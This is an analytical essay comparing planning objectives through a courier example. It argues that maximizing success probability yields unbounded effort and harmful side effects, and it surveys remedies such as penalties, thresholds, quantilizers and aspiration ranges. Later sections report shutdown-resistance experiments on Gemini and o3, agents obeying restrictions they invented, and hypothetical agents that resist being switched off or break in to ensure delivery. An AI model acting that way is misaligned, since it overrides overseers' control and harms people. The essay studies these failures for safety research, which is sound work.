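The courier is at the customer's gate, one step from delivering the parcel. That step costs almost nothing and succeeds with probability 0.999, but if it fails, the parcel is lost for good. Hiring an escort would halve the risk, raising the probability of success to 0.9995, for a fee that is due whether or not the delivery succeeds. What is the highest fee the courier would pay?

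### The price of a smaller risk

The table gives the most that each kind of agent would pay, with two variations for comparison.

| Objective | To halve a risk of 0.001 | To remove a risk of 0.001 | To halve a risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAXPROB | any finite cost | any finite cost | any finite cost |
| Lexicographic criteria | any finite cost | any finite cost | any finite cost |
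| Penalty, D = 2,000 | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.001 units |
| Discounting, γ = 0.999 | a delay of 0.5 steps | a delay of 1 step | a delay of 0.0005 steps |
| GUBS, K = 100, nothing spent yet | 0.52 units | 1.06 units | 0.0005 units |
| GUBS, K = 100, 30 units spent | any finite cost | any finite cost | 0.01 units |
| Required success probability of 0.999 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

MAXPROB and the lexicographic criteria see that 0.9995 is more than 0.999 and never get as far as the fee.

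If the penalty is 2,000, the courier expects to lose 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 units when walking alone and 1 unit with the escort, so the courier will pay a fee of up to 1. This maximum fee falls in proportion to the risk. If each escort in a series halved the remaining risk, they could charge 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, but never more than 2 in total.

The discounting agent earns a reward of 1 on delivery, multiplied by 0.999 for every step of delay. The escort is worth a delay of d steps if 0.9995 × 0.999ᵈ is at least 0.999, which holds for d up to about 0.5. Delays come in whole steps, so the agent refuses an escort who takes even one step to arrive. But it would pay any sum for an escort who is already there, because its reward doesn't include money. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the acceptable delay grows without limit.

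This GUBS example uses the same utility as before, u(C) = exp(−0.1 × C), with K = 100 and a score of 0 for failed runs. Walking alone scores 0.999 × (1 + 100). Hiring an escort for x units scores 0.9995 × (exp(−0.1 × x) + 100). The two scores are equal at x ≈ 0.52, so at this point the agent behaves much like one with a penalty of 1,000. It would pay any fee from the start only if K were at least 1,998.

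The last row describes the planner of Roche and colleagues, which minimizes the cost of successful runs subject to a success probability that the user sets. The courier meets a requirement of 0.999 without the escort, but would hire the escort at any price to meet 0.9995. For a requirement in between, the planner can choose at random between the two policies before the courier sets out, so 0.9992 means hiring the escort for 40 percent of deliveries.

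All these figures follow from the definitions by arithmetic, for a single invented choice. Theorems also support the two most extreme results. Freire and Delgado proved that a lexicographic criterion sets no upper limit on the cost of a tiny gain in the probability of success, and another theorem covers what happens to a GUBS agent as its costs accumulate.

### How past spending raises the price

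The escort adds 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 to the GUBS courier's expected bonus, however much the courier has already spent. But the more it has spent, the less utility it has left to lose by paying the fee:

| Units already spent | Highest fee for halving the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 9.4 |
| 29 | 24 |
| 30 | any finite fee |

Once the courier has spent C units, spending more can reduce utility by at most 0.999 × exp(−0.1 × C). This limit falls to 0.05 at C ≈ 29.95. Beyond that point, any fee, however large, reduces utility by less than the escort is worth.

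The calculation agrees with Freire and colleagues' theorem about C_max, the accumulated cost beyond which the best policy puts goal probability first. For the utility used here, their formula gives a value of 10 × ln(U / B) for each action that is cheaper but riskier than the safest choice. U is the utility the cheaper action would save if the agent had spent nothing so far, and B is K times the probability it would give up. C_max is the largest of these values. For an escort who charges 20 units, U is about 0.864 and B is 0.05, which gives 28.5. As the fee grows, U approaches 0.999 and the result approaches 29.95.

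The smallest difference in success probability between two actions can therefore determine C_max. Halving that difference adds 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 units, to C_max. In the longer of the two rivers that Freire and colleagues tested, C_max was 123 with K = 1. U can't exceed 1, so in some state of that river, a lower-cost action must reduce the probability of success by less than five in a million, yet the probability-first policy rejects it. C_max accounts for every state in the model, so the agent might never visit that one.

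Paying once can also make an agent more willing to pay again. Suppose a courier that has spent 30 units meets a series of escorts, each offering to halve the remaining risk for 10 units. If the courier considers each offer on its own, it hires every escort, because each payment divides its remaining utility by 2.7 while the value of the next escort only halves. If each escort charged 5 units, the courier's utility would shrink more slowly than the value of the next escort, and it would turn down the sixth.

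A short test would miss this change, because an agent that accepts half a unit of extra cost for safety in every low-cost trial could accept unlimited extra cost in a run that has gone badly. A gentler utility function delays the change. With 0.01 in place of 0.1, the agent initially accepts about 5.2 units, and the limit disappears when the accumulated cost reaches about 300. The penalty agent accepts 1 unit throughout.

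### Finished, certain and nearly certain

"Nearly certain" is easy to confuse with "certain", and "certain" with "finished". A MAXPROB agent behaves differently in each case.

Once the courier has delivered the parcel, the run is over. Staying in a goal state has zero cost, so none of the objectives in the table gives the agent a reason to incur any further cost.

Now suppose the courier still has the parcel, but an escort has removed all the risk. An action is then optimal under MAXPROB exactly when every state it might lead to also has P* = 1. The courier can go straight to the door, walk round the block a thousand times first, or damage the customer's flowerbed on the way. All of these are optimal if they can't endanger the delivery and the courier doesn't wait forever.

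Even the average delay has no limit. The courier could toss a coin until it came up heads, wait 2ⁿ steps if that took n tosses, and then deliver. It would succeed with probability 1, but its expected wait would be infinite.

Because a MAXPROB courier is indifferent to cost, it won't accept any added risk to reduce it. It would take a safe route that lasted a century over a one-minute shortcut that failed one time in a trillion. An agent with D = 2,000 would take the shortcut if it saved more than two billionths of a unit of cost.

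The other objectives can still rank policies that are certain to succeed. Lexicographic criteria minimize expected cost, as does a penalty agent unless that cost exceeds D. A discounting agent takes the quickest route. A GUBS agent gets the same bonus from every policy that is certain to succeed, so it chooses among them only by the utility of cost. None of these objectives protects the flowerbed unless the model's costs or the definition of success include it.

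An example from Crispino and colleagues shows how easily a model can omit a cost. A person at home at 11 a.m. has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. Lexicographic criteria always select the earlier departure. The paper suggests that GUBS, with suitable parameters, could select the later one. But every action in the model costs 1, so the two extra hours at home have no value, and both GUBS and an agent with a penalty of 2,000 select the earlier departure. If the model valued those two hours at more than 2 units, the penalty agent would stay at home until 1 p.m.

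Finally, suppose the courier again faces a small risk of failure, 0.001. MAXPROB then ranks its policies only by how much they reduce that risk. If crossing the flowerbed avoids a loose paving stone and lowers the risk to 0.000999, the courier has to cross it. When success was certain, trampling the flowers was one of many equally good options, and whether the courier did it depended on how its software broke ties. Any positive risk, however small, can therefore make the objective require a harmful side effect that it would otherwise only permit.

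### Reaching a goal and maintaining one

The courier at the gate has a different best policy when the goal is to maintain a condition, such as "never lose the parcel", instead of reaching one, such as "deliver the parcel". If the parcel is safe as long as the courier stands still, waiting forever satisfies the maintenance goal with probability 1, while walking to the door satisfies it with probability 0.999. MAXPROB therefore selects waiting forever, even though that policy delivers the parcel with probability 0.

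The two kinds of goal also differ in how long it is worth reducing a small risk. For the courier, reducing risk is worth nothing once the parcel is delivered. Suppose a guard has to keep a warehouse safe for 1,000 nights, with a one-in-a-million risk of a break-in each night. The guard succeeds with probability 0.999, the same as the courier. With D = 2,000, halving the nightly risk is worth about 1 unit over the whole period, or 0.001 units a night. After 500 nights, halving the risk for the remaining nights is still worth about half a unit.

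A MAXPROB guard would pay any finite amount to halve the risk on any of the 1,000 nights, including the last. The same is true if the job lasts a million nights. But if the job has no end and the nightly risk never falls, every policy has a value of 0, as in the endless patrols, so the guard has no reason to pay anything.

An endless task can still have a high probability of success if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the nightly risk starts at 0.0005 and halves every night. The total risk is about 0.001, and some of it remains after every night, so a MAXPROB guard always has a reason to spend more resources on reducing it. If the guard could move everything into a perfectly safe vault, success would become certain. The task would still never end, and the guard would remain indifferent to cost and side effects for as long as it operated.

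### What planners have paid in tests

Experiments so far give only indirect evidence, from problems with larger risks of failure. In Freire and colleagues' river tests, even the safest route can fail. Comparing the probability-first policy with the eGUBS policy in these tests gives an implied rate of extra cost per unit of success probability. On the shorter river, the probability-first policy's cost per successful run was 9.1 units higher and its probability of success was 0.004 higher, a rate of about 2,300 units of cost for a whole unit of probability. On the longer river, the differences were 32.4 units and 0.002, a rate of about 16,000. The published probabilities have only three decimals, so the second rate could be anywhere from about 11,000 to 32,000.

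At that second rate, halving the courier's risk would be worth about 8 units. But the probability-first planner would have chosen the safer route even if its cost had been higher.

Roche and colleagues tested planners with a finite penalty for failure on a driving problem with 1,302 states. With a penalty of 100, the policy always reached the goal. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded with probability about 0.94, even when the user had asked for only 0.15. The first planner eliminated the remaining 6 percent risk of failure and the second did not, so eliminating it must have added between 50 × 0.06 = 3 and 100 × 0.06 = 6 units to the average cost. This matches the behavior described in the penalty row of the table, though the risk here was sixty times larger.

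The lexicographic criterion sets no limit on what an agent will give up for a higher probability of success, but it does not always produce a different plan from a finite penalty for failure. In the 21 competition problems that Kolobov and colleagues solved, it led to the same policies as a penalty of 500.

### Paying for a difference that isn't there

An agent compares calculated probabilities, which may differ from the true ones. For a penalty agent, if every estimate is within e of the truth, the chosen policy's expected cost is at most 2 × D × e above the minimum. With D = 2,000 and an error of one in a million, that is 0.004 units. A MAXPROB or lexicographic agent has no such limit, because it may accept any increase in cost for an apparent gain in probability that is entirely due to error.

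Suppose ten routes all succeed with probability 0.999 and cost 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 units. The courier tests each route 10,000 times and loses about ten parcels on each, give or take three. A MAXPROB courier chooses the route that lost the fewest. Each route is equally likely to be chosen, so the average cost is about 102 units, although the cheapest route costs 1. A lexicographic courier does slightly better because it breaks ties by cost. A courier with D = 2,000 adds 0.2 units to a route's estimated cost for each parcel lost in the test. It prefers the 2-unit route to the 1-unit route only about one time in eight, and almost never chooses a more expensive one.

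More testing helps, but with diminishing returns. Reliably telling a success probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9995 takes roughly 50,000 trials of each option, and each further halving of the risk doubles that number. A MAXPROB agent will still use unlimited resources for each improvement, even as the evidence for it becomes harder to collect.

Solvers can create such differences without any sampling. To find a probability-first policy, Freire and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the actions whose computed probability exactly equals the current best, although the values are still converging. Before stopping, it checks that every rejected action still has a lower computed probability. But the gap may be smaller than the remaining error, so if a lower-cost route's value converges more slowly, the algorithm can reject it in favor of a higher-cost route with the same true probability.

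A stopping rule can also end learning before the agent has encountered a failure. The pseudocode that Chang and Bansal published stops after an episode in which no value changes by more than a set threshold. In the original courier example, suppose "wait" is removed and the step size is one divided by the number of visits. If the courier tries "direct" first and succeeds, its estimate for that route jumps from 0 to 1. A second success changes no values, so learning stops. The courier is left with an estimate of 1 for a route that fails one time in a hundred, and it has never tried "careful". Chang and Bansal's convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies to a learner that keeps going.

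Planners that simulate runs before each move, such as Crispino and colleagues' method for GUBS, have a related problem. With K = 100 and 100 runs of an action, a single simulated failure lowers the average by about 1, which is as large as the gap between a delivery at zero cost and one at infinite cost. An action with a true failure risk of 0.001 has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in those 100 runs. The planner may then choose an action that costs much more and is no safer.

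## Why an agent might never regard its goal as finished, and how to make it stop

The courier in the previous section has nothing left to do once it has delivered the parcel, because in that model it knows that it is in a goal state. A real courier has to infer this from evidence. It may be 99.9 percent sure that the parcel is at the right door, and checking again could make it surer. Some AI safety researchers argue that a powerful agent could keep working forever to reduce the remaining doubt, even if its goal is modest.

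### A small goal and unlimited effort

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than humans, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI that has to make a million paperclips and then stop. The target limits the number of paperclips worth making but not the effort worth spending on them. A reasonable AI, Bostrom writes, "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed, so it expects to gain more from counting the paperclips again than from halting. It could keep building infrastructure for the recounts indefinitely. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a goal that penalizes plans with very wide effects.

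*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which has to fill one cauldron with water. If the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, perhaps by fetching more water in case of a leak. It will also resist being switched off if it expects that to lower its score. *Soft optimizer*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar example in which the task is to paint one car pink. The agent gains nothing by painting a second car, but it still prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999.

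The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's own beliefs determine whether it counts the goal as achieved, and they never reach certainty.
2. The agent weighs no cost against a higher probability of success.
3. Some available action would raise that probability.

It also assumes that the agent really does choose whichever action scores highest.

### How often the courier looks back

Suppose the courier has put the parcel down and is 99.9 percent sure that it chose the right door. If it chose wrongly, each look back reveals the mistake with probability 0.9, and the courier can then correct it. One look raises the probability of success to 0.9999, and a second raises it to 0.99999. Under MAXPROB, n + 1 looks are always better than n, so the courier never has a reason to leave.

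If the delivery counts only once the courier reports back to the depot, no plan is optimal. Looking once more before reporting would improve any plan that reports after n looks, but a courier that looks forever never reports. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy, but the courier's problem may not have one because its beliefs can take infinitely many values.

The second premise matters most. If each look carries a penalty of 1 unit and failure a penalty of 2,000, the first look is worth 0.0009 × 2,000 = 1.8 units and the second only 0.18, so the courier looks once and goes home. The penalty for looking also limits what the courier would do to avoid interruption. The first look has a net value of 0.8 units, so if there is a 1 percent chance that the dispatcher will call the courier away before it can look, the courier would accept a penalty of at most 0.008 units to prevent the call. A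 MAXPROB courier would switch off its phone to prevent the call, however much trouble that caused the dispatcher.

The first premise fails if something outside the agent ends the run. For example, the job could end when the customer signs for the parcel. The courier's doubts would then no longer matter, but its goal would now be to get a signature, which it might forge.

Rounding can also make the computed probability of success exactly 1. This happens after 14 looks if the program stores that probability as a standard floating-point number, but if it stores the probability of failure instead, the courier can keep lowering it for more than 300 looks. A stopping rule that depends on this choice is unreliable.

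The third premise fails if looking back is risky. Suppose each look carries a one-in-a-million chance that the courier steps on the parcel and ruins it. After three looks, a fourth would add more risk than it removes, so even a MAXPROB courier stops. But it might find a safer way to check, such as binoculars. The premise requires only that one helpful action exists, and a more capable agent can usually find more such actions. Whether these include seizing power or resources is a separate dispute. Thorstad challenges the common claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

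### Deadlines, delays and repeated tasks

*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether time limits remove the incentive to keep checking that a goal has been met. Its example, from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, is an AI that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow argues that the AI has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. The essay replies that the AI could use the whole planet to confirm the delivery afterward.

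Discounting has the same limitation. If the courier is rewarded when it reports to the depot and the discount factor γ is 0.999, a look that takes one step lowers its expected reward from 0.999 to 0.9989, so it reports immediately. But if the reward depends on when the parcel reached the door, looking back afterwards doesn't delay the reward and can only help, so the courier keeps looking.

The essay's preferred solution is a fixed deadline, such as "in the next ten minutes". After the deadline, nothing the agent does can change the result. But under MAXPROB, the agent is then indifferent between stopping and continuing. Before the deadline, it may still use everything within reach. An agent that is unsure whether its clock is right also has a reason to continue.

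The essay's other proposal is a repeating goal, such as making ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the planet to recount this year's paperclips might provoke human resistance and so endanger next year's production. After thousands of recounts, that risk is surely greater than the chance of another counting error. But a repeating goal also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off before next year.

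Another reply is that trained systems need not maximize any probability. An agent built on a language model usually works in a loop, which *VReAct* (2026) describes as continuing until the agent decides that it has finished. The agent learned when to stop from its training, which may have put little pressure on it to be more than 99.9 percent sure. As the earlier GRPO example showed, at a 99.9 percent success rate most batches of 512 episodes contain no failure to learn from. Training on success alone is therefore less likely to produce endless checking, but a system could still reason its way to another check.

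### What AI agents do near the end of a task

The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which follows up on reports by Palisade Research that some models sabotage their own shutdown. The model had to request a series of math problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted only an immediate next request as compliance, so a model that tried to save its work first did not comply.

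| Condition for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,000 episodes each) | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 episodes each. But 1,000 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and newer models have replaced all three.

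The researchers attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. When Gemini did not comply after being told to allow a shutdown, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Critics reply that this reasoning is what worries them, because the model saw that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and a clear instruction only outweighed that. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The model may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. This idea appeared in 33 percent of the non-compliant episodes without prior instructions and 89 percent of those with them. Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Researchers still disagree about how much the resistance depends on prompts that stress the goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

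The last condition matters most for the unfinished-goal argument. Models that had tried to protect unfinished work accepted shutdown once they had handed it in. But this is an easy test, because a model that has submitted its answers probably has little left to gain by avoiding shutdown. In a harder test, the model could recheck and correct its answers after submitting them, and only then would it be asked to shut down.

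In longer tasks, agents often do too little. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six AI systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days. The systems completed between 24 and 62 percent of their tasks. Of the 1,936 failures that the researchers classified, 21 percent occurred mainly because the agent did not take or adjust an available action, and 19 percent because it followed restrictions it had invented. One agent, for example, misread a rejected request as an instruction to wait for another record. It saved this misreading in its notes and was still waiting days later.

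One system, Qwen, made 4,504 more tool calls than another, Fable, but completed about as many tasks. Calls to report risks and set up reminders to watch for changes made up about 44 percent of the difference in tool calls.

Software developers already treat failure to stop as an ordinary bug. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls it a "termination miss" when an agent keeps reasoning or using tools after producing its final answer, and also lists the opposite fault, stopping too early. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a common cause of repeated actions. A payment might go through, but the agent receives an error message and pays again. The paper's remedy is to check whether the action worked before retrying, so in that setting an extra check reduces the agent's activity. None of this evidence shows an agent gathering resources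 to become more certain that it had finished a task, but few of these tests gave an agent both the means and a reason to do so.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

The oldest proposed remedy, from planning, is to accept any plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. Goldman and Boddy (1994) propose this in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*. They borrowed the idea from engineers of risky systems, who often limit the failure rate when they can't or don't want to put a value on every outcome. Their planner builds a tree of possible outcomes, extending the most likely unfinished branch first, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that reach the goal. Once the total reaches 1 − ε, it can ignore the unlikely branches that remain.

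With ε = 0.01, the courier's 99.9 percent confidence on the doorstep already meets the requirement, so it may leave without looking back. But it may also look back a million times, because that plan meets the requirement too. Yudkowsky similarly objects that a rule accepting any plan with a probability of success above 0.95 also accepts one at 0.99999999. The agent could even meet the threshold by building a second agent that maximizes the probability of success. The courier's behavior depends on which acceptable plan its software finds first.

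Choosing the acceptable plan with the lowest total penalty rules out pointless looks, provided the model penalizes looking. But the courier may still never stop looking if its threshold is unreachable. Suppose half of its possible mistakes can't be seen from the street. However often it looks, its chance of success never exceeds 99.95 percent, so if it must be 99.99 percent sure before leaving, it will never leave. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds a similar effect in a learner that looks for an option above a target level. If the target is too high, the learner's exploration never settles.

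A threshold can also stop the planner too soon if the planner overlooks a shared cause of failure, like the snowstorm that stopped both couriers in the earlier example of copied documents. In an example from Goldman and Boddy, a skier can try two mountain roads. The chance of a blizzard is 0.1, and each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. If the planner treats the roads as independent, it calculates a 0.992 chance that at least one is clear and accepts the plan at ε = 0.01. The true chance is only about 0.919. Goldman and Boddy therefore also describe a planner that models shared causes. Its plan might have the skier check the weather on the radio and fly to Switzerland if there is a blizzard.

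### Charging for effort and side effects

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a suitable task for an AI as one it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Penalizing effort is one way to enforce such a bound, and it worked for the courier, which looked back only once when the penalty was 2,000. But a penalty protects only what the designer remembered to include, as with the customer's flowerbed.

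A general penalty for side effects might cover those the designer forgot to penalize individually. However, Yudkowsky warns that an agent could then go to extremes to keep its impact low. For example, the courier might spend all night raking its footprints out of the gravel. The harder the agent searches for ways to lower its measured impact, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the measure.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several aims, including deference to humans, honesty and low impact, above the task, which avoids setting a single penalty. Once the agent has satisfied the higher aims, it maximizes the task's score. The courier may therefore still stand on the pavement watching the parcel indefinitely, if doing so counts as harmless. More importantly, though, it would leave when the dispatcher told it to.

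Soares explains why adding an off switch to an ordinary objective is difficult. If the agent expects a higher score when the switch is pressed, it has a reason to press the switch itself, and if it expects a lower score, it has a reason to stop anyone else from pressing it. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but the agent then behaves as if nobody will ever press the switch, so it may build a helper that ignores the switch.

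### Sampling from the better plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution, such as the actions human couriers take and how often they take them. It sorts these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the best one, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

Suppose 1,000 human couriers have just put down a parcel. The table lists what they do next, from the most to the least likely to ensure delivery:

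| Next action | Human couriers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in and leave the parcel on the kitchen table | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Guard the doorstep until evening | 4 | 4% | 40% |
| Ring and wait for the customer | 95 | 95% | 50% |
| Look back once | 300 | 0% | 0% |
| Walk away | 600 | 0% | 0% |

A MAXPROB courier would always break in. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer usually rings and waits, which is more reliable than what most human couriers do. If a break-in causes 5,000 units of damage, the average damage per delivery is 5 units for the human couriers, 50 for this quantilizer and 5,000 for the MAXPROB courier. Taylor proved that for any cost that is never negative, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody told the agent about the cost.

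The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If one human courier in ten breaks in, the quantilizer breaks in every time. If people hardly ever try the only good solution, the quantilizer will rarely find it.

Another weakness is that the risk accumulates with repetition. Over 100 deliveries, the courier with q = 0.1 has a 63 percent chance of breaking in at least once, compared with about 10 percent for a human courier. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole policies and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing them, so planning itself need not be much harder than ordinary optimization.

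A quantilizer that imitates human couriers is unlikely to build a second agent to maximize the probability of a delivery, because few human couriers do so.

### Aiming at a level instead of a maximum

In the basic version of Jobst Heitzig and colleagues' method (*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*), the user gives the agent an exact target for the expected total of some quantity. The agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest expected totals that its policies allow. If the courier's target is a delivery probability of 0.995, it can choose "careful" five times in nine and "direct" otherwise.

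As with the earlier α-MCMP criterion, an exact target can require the agent to fail on purpose. If the courier gets the same target when it is already on the doorstep and 99.9 percent sure, it has to take the parcel away again about one time in 250.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the exact value with a range and allows several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. At each step, the algorithm picks any action and, if necessary, randomizes between it and others to bring the expected totals back into the range. After seeing the result, it adjusts the range to what is still achievable. If the courier's range is 0.993 to 0.995 and the algorithm first picks "direct", the courier takes that route with probability 2/3 and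 "careful" otherwise.

Unlike a minimum threshold, a range of allowed success probabilities can rule out excessive checking through its upper limit. If the range is 0.99 to 0.9995, the courier on the doorstep may walk away but may not look back even once, because one look would raise its chance of success to 0.9999. However, the limit applies only to the average chance of success. The courier could look back a million times with probability 0.4 and leave otherwise, and its overall chance of success would be about 0.9994, within the range. Limiting the expected number of looks to two would forbid this plan, but would still allow the courier to look a million times with probability one in a million, since the expected number of looks would be only one.

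Dima and colleagues therefore use the remaining freedom to favor cautious actions. One of their criteria measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people. They advise against minimizing any of these measures outright, because that would bring back extreme optimization. Instead, the agent chooses actions at random, with safer ones more likely.

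Their guarantee requires a correct model in which no state can recur, so every run has a last step. The courier can then look back only as many times as it has steps left. A step limit would also stop a MAXPROB courier, but only after it had used every step.
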